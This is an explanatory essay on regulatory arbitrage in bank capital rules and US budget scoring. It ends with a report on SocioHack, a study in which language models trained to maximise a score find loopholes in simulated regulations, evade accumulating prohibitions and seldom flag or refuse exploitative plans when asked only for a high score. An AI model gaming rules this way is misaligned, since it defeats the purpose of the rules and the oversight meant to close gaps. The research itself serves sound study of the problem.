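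Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans with a risk weight of 100%, and earns 0.1% a year, or $100,000, after paying interest on the money it borrowed to fund them. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) estimates roughly that margin from the few banks that published figures, and assumes that shareholders want a return five percentage points above that of a safe investment.

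| Where the loans are | Share of the guarantee that counts | Capital required | Return on that capital above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | Not applicable | $8 million | 1.25% |
| In a conduit, with a guarantee of more than a year | 50% | $4 million | 2.5% |
| In a conduit, with a guarantee of up to a year (US rule from 2004) | 10% | $0.8 million | 12.5% |
| In a conduit, with a guarantee of up to a year (before 2004) | 0% | None | No capital to divide by |

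The business is worth doing only if it needs less than $2 million of capital, since $100,000 is 5% of that. On the balance sheet, its return would badly disappoint shareholders. The last row slightly overstates the saving, because banks usually also fully guaranteed 5–10% of a conduit's assets and needed capital for that part.

A short guarantee was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of cash. The bank had to repay investors as long as the conduit's assets were not in default, so in principle investors would bear the loss if the loans went bad. But banks defined default by measures that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments or a fall in credit rating below investment grade. Half the outstanding paper matured within 28 days, so investors who heard bad news could wait a few weeks and collect their money from the bank before anyone declared a default.

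In *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000), the Federal Reserve economist David Jones traced capital arbitrage to the gap between the capital that the rules required and the risk that banks thought they were taking. By 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had moved roughly $200 billion of non-mortgage assets, equal to about a quarter of their risk-weighted loans, into conduits and similar vehicles. But Jones argued that arbitrage works as a safety valve when a rule requires far more capital than a safe loan needs, and that blocking it without fixing the risk weights could drive banks out of sound lending.

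### Expected loss notes

Accountants made the first serious attempt to stop the practice. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had hidden debts in vehicles built much like conduits. In January 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, issued an interpretation known as FIN 46. It required whoever bore most of a vehicle's expected losses, or received most of its expected returns, to include all of the vehicle's assets and debts in their own accounts. For conduits with big sponsors, that was usually the sponsoring bank. Citigroup had about $55 billion in conduits at the time and Bank One had $39.5 billion.

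Bankers examined at least three ways out, according to CFO. In one, the companies that had sold loans to a conduit would take the loans back into their own accounts, but few were willing. In another, three or more banks would merge their conduits so that no bank bore a majority of the losses, but that would have exposed each bank to its competitors' lending decisions.

Most banks chose a third way, the expected loss note. An outside investor bought a note that absorbed the first losses on the conduit's assets, and the bank made it just large enough to cover most of the losses that a statistical model predicted. The investor then had to report the whole conduit as its own. These investors were often hedge funds, according to GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle*.

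Mellon, a bank with $1.2 billion in its conduit, had trouble identifying an expected loss that it could sell to an investor. It had not come close to a loss in 12 years, but its accountants would not accept an estimate of zero. Its staff assumed that every asset whose rating fell would default, ran thousands of simulations, and arrived at an expected loss of less than 0.1%. An investor who stood to lose about $1 million was therefore treated, for accounting purposes, as the owner of the conduit's $1.2 billion in assets.

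An invented example shows why that moved so little risk. Say a $100 million conduit loses $60,000 in 99 years out of 100 and $5 million in the other year. Its expected annual loss is

0.99 × $60,000 + 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $109,400.

An investor who covers the first $100,000 of losses each year has an expected loss of $60,400, or 55% of the total, and so must consolidate the conduit. In the bad year, the investor still pays $100,000 and the bank pays $4.9 million. Banks hold capital to cover losses in such a year, but the consolidation test gave that year little weight because it was based on average losses.

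Nearly all the large American sponsors sold these notes. Acharya and colleagues report that Citibank was left with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. By 2004, Bank of America had $45.4 billion of conduits off its balance sheet and $7.7 billion on it.

### The 2004 capital charge

Bank regulators had decided that the accounting rule FIN 46 would make banks hold too much capital. *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), issued by the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, let banks permanently exclude conduit assets from their risk-weighted total, even if accounting rules required them to consolidate the conduit. In exchange, banks would have to hold capital against short-term guarantees, which had previously required none.

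The agencies recognized that even a short guarantee exposed a bank to bad loans. They had proposed to count 20% of the guarantee, but commenters in seven of 13 letters called that too high given banks' small past losses. The final figure was 10%. Some in the industry had wanted 7%, according to American Banker's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*. The agencies also let a guarantee qualify for the low charge if it excluded assets 90 days overdue, rather than the 60 days they had first proposed.

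The original proposal, which counted 20% of the guarantee, would not have stopped the business either. With the figures in the table, the bank would have needed $1.6 million of capital and earned 6.25% on it, still more than shareholders wanted. Counting 50%, as the rules already did for longer guarantees, would have made the business unprofitable.

Banks could not easily game the rule by moving their guarantees into the trading book, the part of a bank that holds assets for resale, where a different capital formula applied. The agencies blocked this for anything that served as a conduit guarantee "in form or in substance", but they did not apply a test of substance to the main question of who would bear the losses.

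American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. The agencies refused to exempt conduits from it. But the ratio used the accounting balance sheet, and banks had used the expected loss notes to take the conduits off it. With the notes and the 2004 exemption, banks kept conduit assets out of both the leverage ratio and the risk-based ratio.

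Commercial banks' paper with short guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Credit was booming everywhere in those years, so the timing alone proves little. Acharya and colleagues found better evidence in data on 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity for their size sponsored more conduits with short guarantees, but not more with full guarantees. Full guarantees gave investors nearly the same protection but saved the banks no capital. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for conduits as for ordinary loans, and their banks sponsored none.

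### Who bore the losses after August 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Many investors stopped buying new paper, and the American market for it shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

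Acharya and colleagues used ratings reports on nearly every conduit to find out what happened to investors who held the conduits' commercial paper when the run began. They followed about $1.4 trillion of it until December 2008.

| Type of guarantee | Paper in July 2007 | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Short guarantee against a cash shortage | $844 billion | 0% |
| Full guarantee | $204 billion | 0% |
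| Guarantee that let the conduit delay repayment | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle, partly funded by unguaranteed debt | $104 billion | 16.6% |

The guarantees that regulators had treated as nearly riskless protected investors as well as full guarantees did. Across all guarantee types, 97.5% of the commercial paper escaped default. Few banks published the losses on their conduits' assets, so the study had to assume loss rates. If the assets lost 5% of their value, sponsors would have lost $68 billion and outside investors less than $2 billion. A 15% loss would have raised those figures to $204 billion and about $5 billion. State Street, which did publish figures, lost about 23% before tax on its conduits' assets.

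A 5–15% loss on the $100 million portfolio would be $5–15 million, while the rule required $0.8 million of capital. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $12.5 billion in conduits and $1.3 billion of capital. It needed a bailout eight days after the run began.

Even an 8% capital charge would not have covered the worst losses. Its main benefit would have been to make most conduits unprofitable. The 30 largest sponsors would have needed only $69 billion to meet it, about 6% of their capital. Bankers who cited the conduits' good record were partly right, because conduits that held customer bills and other ordinary receivables kept more of their funding during the run. But the low charge also applied to mortgage securities, for which a record from good years was a poor guide.

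### A ratio that ignores risk weights

After the crisis, American accounting standard setters replaced the expected-loss test with one based on who controlled a vehicle and had a significant stake in its results. Regulators ended the conduit exemption in 2010. The Basel Committee added a leverage ratio of at least 3% as a backstop, which counts many commitments that a balance sheet leaves out.

Relabelling a risky asset as a safe one does not help a bank meet a leverage ratio. If regulators had counted the $100 million conduit in full, a 3% ratio would have required $3 million of capital, and the resulting 3.3% return would not have satisfied shareholders. But a leverage ratio is only as good as its measure of total assets, as the expected loss notes showed.

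A leverage ratio creates a new distortion because it requires the same capital for safe and risky assets. The Basle Committee foresaw this in 1988, when it preferred risk weights partly because they do not deter banks from holding safe assets. Suppose a bank has $700 million of government bonds and $300 million of company loans. The 8% risk-weighted rule requires $24 million of capital and a 3% leverage ratio requires $30 million, so the bank must hold $30 million. It can then swap $75 million of bonds for risky loans without adding capital, because 8% of $375 million is also $30 million.

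A backstop therefore works best if it is low enough that it seldom determines how much capital an honest bank must hold, though a low one leaves more room for arbitrage. American regulators concluded that theirs had become too tight and was discouraging large banks from trading government bonds. In November 2025 they loosened it, with effect from April 2026. The change cut the requirement by less than 2% for the largest banking groups, but by more than a quarter for their subsidiary banks. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, had opposed the plan because it would reduce the capital in those subsidiaries.

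### Synthetic risk transfers and private credit

Banks have since found other ways to reduce the capital they must hold. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans and pays investors to cover the first losses on them. The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2024 that banks had done this with more than $1.1 trillion of assets since 2016, nearly two thirds of them in Europe.

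Suppose investors cover the first $12.5 million of losses on the $100 million portfolio. Under the standard American formula, the bank can give the remaining $87.5 million a risk weight of 20%, so its required capital falls from $8 million to $1.4 million. If the loans lose $10 million, the investors bear the whole loss, which supports the banks' claim that the transfer of risk is real. The investors usually hand over the cash at the start, so the bank doesn't depend on their ability to pay later.

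The case is weaker when the investors have borrowed from other banks, a practice the IMF has warned about. If a fund borrowed $8 million of its $12.5 million from a second bank with no other security, a $10 million loss would wipe out the fund's own $4.5 million and cost that bank $5.5 million. The first bank has still transferred its risk, but more than half the loss has stayed in the banking system. The protection can also expire before the loans do, and investors may charge much more to renew it in a recession.

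Banks also lend to private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it to companies. The economists Sergey Chernenko, Robert Ialenti and David Scharfstein attribute some of these funds' growth to capital rules. A bank that lends $65 million directly to companies needs $5.2 million of capital. If it instead lends that amount to a fund that owns $100 million of such loans, its loan may qualify for a risk weight of 20%, and the bank would then need about $1 million.

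That gap is as wide as some of those the conduits exploited, but here the fund's investors lose $35 million before the bank loses anything. Banks add that most investors in these funds cannot withdraw suddenly, whereas buyers of 30-day paper could. Federal Reserve economists reported in May 2025 that large American banks had committed about $95 billion to private credit vehicles, up from $8 billion in 2013. They judged that the banks could cope if the funds drew all of it at once. The International Monetary Fund, using a much broader measure, reported that October that American and European banks had about $4.5 trillion of exposure to non-bank financial firms of all kinds.

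The first-loss cushion protects a bank only if the loans behind it exist. The American car lender Tricolor, which had borrowed from banks against its customers' loans, went bankrupt in September 2025. JPMorgan Chase lost $170 million, and prosecutors later accused Tricolor's executives of pledging the same loans to more than one lender. The alleged fraud could have happened under any capital rule, so the case is weak evidence about arbitrage. The Bank of England is now testing how private credit funds and the banks that finance them would behave in a severe downturn, and plans to publish its final results in early 2027.

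## United States budget rules and bills written for the official score

Few real institutions come closer than the United States Congress to choosing policies by a metric and a list of constraints. Congress judges much of its tax and spending legislation by one forecast, called the bill's score, in which the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how much a bill would raise or lower federal deficits over about ten years. Bills that use a fast procedure called reconciliation must also obey a written list of prohibitions, the Byrd rule.

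Budget scoring only partly resembles futarchy. Agency staff make the forecast, where futarchy would use a betting market. Most legislators also want tax cuts or new programmes more than they want a good score, so they treat the score as a limit. But they know how the staff calculate it, and can ask for estimates of drafts and rewrite a bill until it fits.

### Reconciliation and the six Byrd tests

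A controversial bill normally needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because a minority can otherwise prolong debate indefinitely. A simple majority can pass a reconciliation bill because the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 limits debate on it to 20 hours, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* explains. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that sets how much each committee must save or how much it may add to the deficit.

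Committees soon used the fast procedure for other things. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 items in one bill that were unrelated to its budget targets. He wanted a rule that would keep reconciliation useful for reducing deficits and leave everything else to ordinary debate. The first column below paraphrases the six tests in the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025).

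| A provision breaks the rule if it | Interest the test mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Changes neither spending nor revenue | The minority's power to hold up ordinary legislation |
| Adds to the deficit when its committee has missed its target | The agreed limit on the deficit |
| Falls outside its committee's subject | Other committees' say over their own subjects |
| Has budget effects that are "merely incidental" to its policy effects | The minority's power to hold up ordinary legislation |
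| Adds to deficits after the years the bill covers, unless the rest of the committee's title makes up for it | Future taxpayers |
| Changes Social Security pensions or disability benefits | People who depend on them |

The rule takes effect only if a senator objects to a provision. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill goes ahead. Waiving the rule or overturning the presiding officer's ruling takes 60 votes.

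### Tax cuts with expiry dates

The ban on adding to later deficits appears to rule out permanent, unfunded tax cuts. Drafters got around the ban by writing tax cuts that expire.

The 2001 tax act set President George W. Bush's tax cuts to end on 31 December 2010, nine months before the end of the budget period. The early date helped keep their estimated cost within the permitted $1.35 trillion. As a result, the act abolished the estate tax for people who died in 2010 and restored it for people who died in 2011.

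Congress extended nearly all of the Bush tax cuts for two years in 2010. In January 2013 it made the lower income tax rates permanent for individuals earning up to $400,000 and couples earning up to $450,000, and let the top rate return to 39.6% above those thresholds. It kept the estate tax, with a much larger exemption. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, estimated that 82% of the Bush tax cuts became permanent.

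In 2017 Republicans paired a lower corporate tax rate with enough new revenue to make it permanent, but set most of the individual tax cuts to expire after 2025. The next table shows official cost estimates, as reported in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Congressional Research Service Updates Its Report on the Expiring Provisions*.

| Expiring parts of the 2017 act | Cost of extending them to 2034 | What Congress did in 2025 |
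|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | $3.3 trillion | Made nearly all of them permanent and raised the child credit from $2,000 to $2,200 |
| Estate tax | $167 billion | Made the larger exemption permanent and raised it to $15 million |
| Business taxes | $551 billion | Made most of them permanent, including immediate write-offs for equipment |

The cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts had also grown by about half since the first estimate in 2018, according to *Tax Cut Extensions Are 50% Larger* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits.

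An expiry date can matter. The expiry date in the Bush tax cuts gave Democrats the leverage to raise the top rate in 2013, and the larger child tax credit they passed for 2021 alone did lapse. But voters experience the end of a long-standing tax cut as a tax increase, so the date is a poor guide to what the cut will eventually cost.

### Moving money across the ten-year line

A bill can also score well by collecting revenue earlier than the government otherwise would. A 2006 reconciliation act let high earners convert ordinary retirement accounts into Roth accounts from 2010. Savers who convert pay tax on the money immediately instead of when they withdraw it. Someone who converts $100,000 at a tax rate of 25% pays $25,000 now. If the account would have doubled before she withdrew it, the government gives up $50,000 later. The two sums may be worth about the same once interest is included,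 but a score that stops before the withdrawal includes only the $25,000 gain.

The 2017 act did something similar with research costs. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years instead of taking it at once. A company that spends $100 million a year could deduct only $10 million in the first year, then $30 million, $50 million, $70 million and $90 million, and the full $100 million from the sixth year on. Over the first five years, this adds $250 million to its taxable income and $52.5 million to its tax at the 21% corporate rate, all within the period that the score covered. The change was officially expected to raise about $120 billion. In 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction and let companies speed up the deductions they had postponed.

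The 2025 tax and spending act puts its costs early and its savings late. Using the ordinary scoring method, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that it would add $602 billion to the deficit in 2027 but only $225 billion in 2032. New deductions for tips and overtime end after 2028, and states start paying part of the cost of food aid in 2028. If Congress keeps the temporary provisions, the ten-year cost rises by another $858 billion. With that increase and interest included, the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* gives a total of about $5 trillion.

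### Two scores for one bill

In 2025 Republicans wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent without paying for them, which the Byrd rule seemed to forbid. They avoided this obstacle by changing the baseline used to score the bill.

A bill's score is the difference between forecast deficits with the bill and a baseline forecast without it. By law, CBO's baseline generally assumes that temporary tax cuts will expire on schedule. Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, had CBO score the bill against a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that 26 provisions of the 2017 act would continue whether or not the bill passed.

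The table compares the two scores of the Senate bill. The totals on the ordinary baseline come from CRFB's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, and those on Graham's baseline come from the Congressional Budget Office (2025). The budget resolution allowed the Finance Committee's title, which contained the tax cuts, to add $1.5 trillion to deficits.

| | Ordinary baseline | Graham's baseline |
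|---|---|---|
| Whole bill, ten-year effect on deficits | +$3,253 billion | −$508 billion |
| Finance title alone | +$3,466 billion | −$295 billion |
| Finance title within its $1.5 trillion limit | No | Yes |
| Finance title adds to deficits after 2034 | Yes | No |

Extending the 26 provisions accounts for the whole gap. On the ordinary baseline, their cost of about $3,761 billion is part of what the bill does. Graham's baseline already includes it, so the score becomes

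3,253 − 3,761 = −$508 billion.

People would pay the same taxes and the government would borrow the same amount under either score. The final act had the same gap, with one score showing an increase in deficits of about $3.4 trillion and the other a decrease of about $366 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

The new baseline made at least one item look worse for the budget. The 2017 act had suspended a tax break for moving expenses, and extending the suspension raises money. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Estimated Revenue Effects Relative to the Present Law Baseline* shows the item raising $13.6 billion. Its *Estimated Revenue Effects Relative to a Current Policy Baseline*, which covers an earlier draft, shows the item losing $0.9 billion, because that baseline already included the suspension and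 the bill added an exception to it.

The current policy baseline is most useful to a drafter when combined with an expiry date. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year. If Congress first enacts it for one year, it scores as $100 billion. If Congress then makes it permanent using a current policy baseline, the extension scores as zero. After ten years the tax cut has cost $1 trillion, but the recorded cost is only $100 billion. The 2017 tax cuts followed a similar pattern. The cuts for individuals were due to expire after 2025, so the 2017 score excluded their cost beyond that date. The 2025 score also excluded that cost, since the baseline assumed the cuts would continue.

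### How the Senate accepted the new baseline

Democrats wanted to argue about the baseline before Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules. Republicans declined to meet with her about it. According to The Hill's *Senate GOP declines to meet with parliamentarian*, a Budget Committee spokesperson wrote on X that no meeting was needed because section 312 of the Budget Act gave Graham the authority to set the baseline.

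The majority leader, John Thune, then objected to his own side's bill, citing the ban on adding to later deficits. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that he did this so the presiding officer could reject the objection. The presiding officer, a Republican senator, said he had to rely on the Budget Committee's estimates and would find no violation unless its chairman reported one. When Democrats questioned him, he confirmed that the Senate had never used any baseline but the ordinary one to enforce these rules on a reconciliation bill. He also confirmed that the Finance title used a current-policy baseline for taxes and a current-law baseline for health programmes such as Medicaid.

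Democrats appealed, and the Senate upheld the ruling by 53 votes to 47. It did the same by the same margin when Thune raised the Finance Committee's $1.5 trillion limit. The 60-vote requirement for overturning a ruling was supposed to make the Byrd rule hard to evade, but here it protected the evasion because the ruling was that the bill broke no rule.

### Arguing before the parliamentarian

Most disputes under the Byrd rule reach the parliamentarian, in a process that Senate staff call the "Byrd bath". Staff from the party writing the bill usually discuss drafts with her first. Aides from both parties then meet her and argue over individual provisions. If she advises that a provision breaks the rule, its drafters can drop it, rewrite it or try to find 60 votes. Roll Call's *Parties make more 'Byrd rule' arguments to parliamentarian* (2021) describes one session about an $86 billion rescue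 of failing pension plans, which Republicans called a bailout. The rescue stayed in the bill and became law.

Before the vote, opponents with a strong reason to find a hidden problem can examine a provision in bipartisan meetings with the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough. How well that works depends partly on the test she has to apply. In 2021 Democrats tried three times to put immigration relief into a reconciliation bill. They first proposed permanent residence for about eight million people, then a new cutoff date in an existing residence law, and finally temporary permission to stay and work. Roll Call's *Democrats pitch parliamentarian on immigration relief* (2021) covers the meeting on the third plan. MacDonough advised against all three because the policy outweighed the budget effect each time, and she compared the third plan's effects with those of the earlier ones. A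 list of banned immigration provisions might well have missed the third plan.

In 2015, Republicans got a proposal past the same "merely incidental" test by rewriting it, a clear example of the nearest unblocked strategy. They wanted to repeal the requirement that Americans have health insurance or pay a penalty. MacDonough advised that repeal would change national policy far more than it changed the budget, so the Senate kept the requirement and cut the penalty to zero. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people considered this equivalent to repeal, but MacDonough allowed it, reasoning that penalties are a matter of revenue and that the requirement itself remained. President Obama vetoed that bill, but Congress used the same device in the 2017 tax act.

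In 2025 MacDonough advised against provisions on oil and gas leasing and public land sales, among others, according to Fox News. She also opposed the first version of a plan to make states pay for food aid, and a plan to end funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator. Republicans rewrote both plans, and the final act makes many states share food-aid costs and cuts the regulator's maximum funding by nearly half.

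On 1 July, shortly before the final vote, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer objected to three lines on the first page that named the bill the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). The presiding officer struck them out because a name changes neither spending nor revenue. The bill kept its tax title, which would add about $3.5 trillion to deficits on the ordinary baseline.

### How a majority can go around her

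MacDonough's advice is not binding. NOTUS's *Byrd Bath* explains that the presiding officer can rule against it, and that if the minority appeals, a simple majority can set the appeal aside. Senators call this the "nuclear option" because the other party can use the precedent later. In the baseline dispute, Republicans avoided an open conflict by treating the question as Graham's to answer.

The majority can also create a new procedural question and vote on that instead. In May 2025 Republicans wanted to use a fast procedure to revoke California's permission to set its own vehicle emission standards, but MacDonough had advised that the procedure did not apply. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, complained in the Congressional Record (2025) that they were inventing a point of order to avoid overruling her advice directly.

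A majority leader can also replace the parliamentarian. Republican leaders dismissed Robert Dove in 2001 after he gave budget advice they disliked. In June 2026 President Trump demanded that Thune fire MacDonough, who had advised against $1 billion in Secret Service money connected to a planned White House ballroom. Thune defended her as a fair referee whose rulings "break both ways" (Roll Call, *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again*, 2026). Republicans had already taken the ballroom money out of the bill (Ferris, *Senate Republicans drop Trump ballroom funding from immigration bill*, 2026). So she still had influence a year after the baseline dispute, at least over provisions the majority could do without.

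One other safeguard, a 2010 pay-as-you-go law, still used the ordinary baseline, so the tax cuts counted in full. The law requires automatic spending cuts when new laws add to deficits, but Congress reset the running total to zero before any spending cuts began.

### The arguments over baselines and expiry dates

Republicans say the ordinary baseline misdescribes what Congress did. In *Crapo Statement on JCT Analysis of Tax Title*, Finance Committee chairman Crapo argues that extending tax cuts people already have changes neither tax policy nor revenue, and that a score should measure changes from the status quo. The White House (2026) likewise said that a baseline that includes the 2017 cuts is the more appropriate benchmark. On the Senate floor, Thune pointed out that the Obama administration had used a current policy baseline when it made most of the Bush tax cuts permanent. Graham cited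 earlier Budget chairmen who had adjusted baselines for a farm bill in 2008 and for the Head Start preschool programme in 2022.

Supporters of renewing expiring tax cuts can reasonably complain that the scoring rules are inconsistent. The law requires the Congressional Budget Office to assume that some large spending programmes, including food aid, will continue after they formally expire. Renewing one of these programmes at the same level is therefore scored as having no cost, while renewing a tax cut is scored as a cost.

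Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, replied in the Congressional Record (2025) that none of these precedents involved reconciliation, and that the official estimate of the Obama-era extension had used current law. The Tax Policy Center's *No Matter How Congress Labels It, Extending 2017 Tax Cuts Will Cost* makes the more basic objection that Congress will have to raise other taxes, cut spending or borrow to cover the cost, regardless of the official score.

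I think the objection to changing baselines partway through is stronger than the objection to using either one. If Congress had assumed in 2017 that temporary tax cuts would continue, the official score would have included the individual cuts for all ten years. The act would have exceeded its $1.5 trillion limit and added to later deficits. Republicans used expiry dates to meet the limits in 2017 and then disregarded those dates in 2025. In the 2025 bill, they also counted the new deductions for tips and overtime as temporary, so a later Congress could extend those at no official cost too.

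Some conservatives are also unhappy with reconciliation. The Manhattan Institute's *A Better Byrd Rule* criticizes it for steering Congress towards bills that increase deficits and then restraining them mainly through norms and private conversations. In 2026 Republicans used reconciliation to fund several years of immigration enforcement, which Congress normally funds annually with votes from both parties. Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House committee in charge of annual funding, called that "a bad practice", though he mostly blamed Senate Democrats for it.

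## Language models searching for loopholes in rules

Specialists found the loopholes in tax, banking and budget law through slow, expensive work. A language model can read the same rules and suggest hundreds of plans in an afternoon.

Some researchers have tested this ability by asking a model to find a loophole. Others give the model a score to raise, without mentioning loopholes, and observe what it does. The second method is the better guide to institutions that rank proposals by a metric, because a proposer there may care only about the score.

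### How SocioHack works

Liu and colleagues used the second method in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They rebuilt 32 of these from real regulations whose loopholes regulators had later closed. One is an American securities rule that protects company insiders who schedule their share sales in advance. Another covers the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new company that then files for bankruptcy. The researchers removed the later amendments from each regulation and kept them as an answer key.

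Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes of ten general kinds, such as a threshold that people can stay just below. The last 20 retell those stories in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so a model cannot rely on what it has read about real institutions.

In each round the model sees the rules, the scoring criteria and a list of prohibitions, and writes six plans. A second model acts as a simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences and adds up the points. The first model never sees that list or the rules for working out consequences. A plan that breaks a prohibition earns nothing. For any other plan,

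reward = eligibility + rank.

Eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise. Rank ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how the plan's score compares with the others in its round. The maximum reward is therefore 2, and it does not depend on the purpose of the regulation.

Training then makes high-reward plans more likely. Each successful loophole becomes a new prohibition in the model's input for the next round. After ten rounds, the model has written 60 plans for that system.

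### What the trained model found

The table shows results for the 32 systems based on real regulations. Recall is the share of real amendments that closed a gap used by at least one of the model's plans. Precision is the share of the model's loophole plans that matched a real amendment. Every method had the same limit on the number of plans.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to raise its score | 61.25% | 90.85% |
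| Untrained model, all plans in one batch | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Untrained model, shown the growing list of prohibitions | 42.81% | 79.32% |

The trained model did best, but an untrained model that wrote 60 plans aimed at a high score (second row) still anticipated more than half of the amendments. On the planted loopholes, training gave no clear advantage. The trained model's recall was about 52% in both the realistic and the fictional versions, while the untrained model's batch of plans reached 60.6% in the fictional ones. The model seems to have had most of its ability to find loopholes before training.

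Training made the loopholes harder to close. When Liu and colleagues pooled the plans from different methods and added prohibitions over five rounds, the trained model's loopholes survived much longer than those from the evolutionary search. The skill also carried over to planted loopholes, where a model trained only on the real regulations beat models trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points of recall. Four other open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reached 46–52% on the real regulations after the same training.

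In one example, a model planned airline ticket purchases for a traveller who earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The model recommended "hidden city" tickets, where someone who wants to reach a connecting city buys a cheaper ticket to a place beyond it and gets off early. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage, because the airline would send a checked bag to the final destination, and not linking a frequent flyer account to such bookings, because that could expose the traveller to penalties. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

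### Thirty-month stays and product hopping

American drug law is a good test of whether each new prohibition removes the cause of a problem. Under the Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, a brand-name company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay approval of the generic drug for 30 months. Companies learned to sue again over another patent and start another delay. The law is meant to protect patients' access to cheaper drugs, but a brand-name company earns more for every month it keeps the competitor out.

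Liu and colleagues gave the model a version of these rules without the later reforms. They then compared the order in which it found loopholes with the order of the real reforms.

| Loophole, in the order the model exploited it | Real response |
|---|---|
| Several 30-month delays for one generic application | Congress allowed only one from 2003 |
| Settlements that pay the generic company to wait | The Supreme Court exposed them to antitrust suits in 2013 |
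| Extra protection for reformulated drugs, repeated lawsuits, and "product hopping", or moving patients to a slightly changed drug | Bills in Congress, still not law in 2026 |

The match is impressive, but the model had probably read about all of these reforms before the experiment, and it might have found the loopholes in this order because people have written most about the oldest ones. Liu and colleagues describe the match as only a tendency, since reward, rather than dates, guides the model's search. The fictional systems are better evidence that memory doesn't explain everything, because the model cannot have read about the laws of an invented guild.

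The researchers also let training run for 100 rounds on five of the systems. In the drug system, the model found 64 distinct loopholes, and 58 prohibitions accumulated. Later plans often kept the same underlying scheme and adapted to the wording of the latest prohibition, an example of the nearest unblocked strategy. The prohibitions tended to address whatever had visibly earned the points, while the rules still rewarded delay.

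| System | Loopholes found | Prohibitions by the end | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing rules | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The last column makes the prohibitions look more effective than the number of loopholes does. In most of these systems the best score came early and later plans scored lower, so the prohibitions did reduce the gains from evasion. In four of the five systems, no plan passed in the final round. That might be good news, or 50 prohibitions might have become hard for an honest plan to satisfy too.

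### Penalties, self-criticism and refusals

When Liu and colleagues raised the penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but its recall stayed roughly flat. They multiplied the penalties in all 32 real-regulation systems by factors from 0 to 20. In the social media system, for example, a plan earns a point for every 1,000 views, loses 10 if the platform removes the content and loses 100 if it suspends the account. At the highest setting, the plan lost 2,000 points for a suspension.

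This makes sense if the penalties apply mainly to people who are caught breaking a rule. A plan that complies with every rule seldom incurs them, however large they are. Tax penalties differ because a court can impose them on an arrangement that followed the words of the statute.

Changing the training process did little better. Average recall across three high-stakes systems, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy, was 70% with no defence. The most effective defence reduced recall to 57% by making the model's output less random, partly because a less varied search finds fewer results of any kind.

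The researchers also asked the model to criticize its own plans, and it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It did reasonably well when a plan raised an explicit legal or ethical issue, but it tended to miss plans that relied on an ambiguous procedure or the interaction between two rules. Many of the tax shelters and voting laws that courts have had to deal with are of this second kind.

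Refusals depended on wording. A model often refused when the researchers told it to hack a system and find a loophole, but almost never when they asked for the highest score under the same rules, even though the resulting plans used loopholes. A company could therefore get evasive plans from a model without asking for anything improper, and perhaps without noticing that the plans were evasive.

### How far to trust the simulation

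SocioHack used models to simulate what each plan would achieve and to judge whether it matched a real amendment, and no real regulators, airlines or patients took part. Liu and colleagues checked both the simulations and the match judgments against human judgment. The judge model's label matched the final human label on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and amendments, although the two people who first labelled each pair agreed only 83% of the time. Reviewers accepted the simulator's output for a plan in about 90% of their ratings.

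They also tested whether the model had merely learned which plans succeed in the simulator. Given a successful plan and an unsuccessful one, it picked the successful one 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. So it was probably exploiting the written rules, as intended.

A bigger worry is that the judge may be too generous to broad plans. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the airline plan may be an example. Someone who lists every well-known trick for cheap flights will match most of the amendments without working out how to combine them. In a few cases the judge even credited a plan for doing what the amendment required, such as removing a website's pre-ticked boxes.

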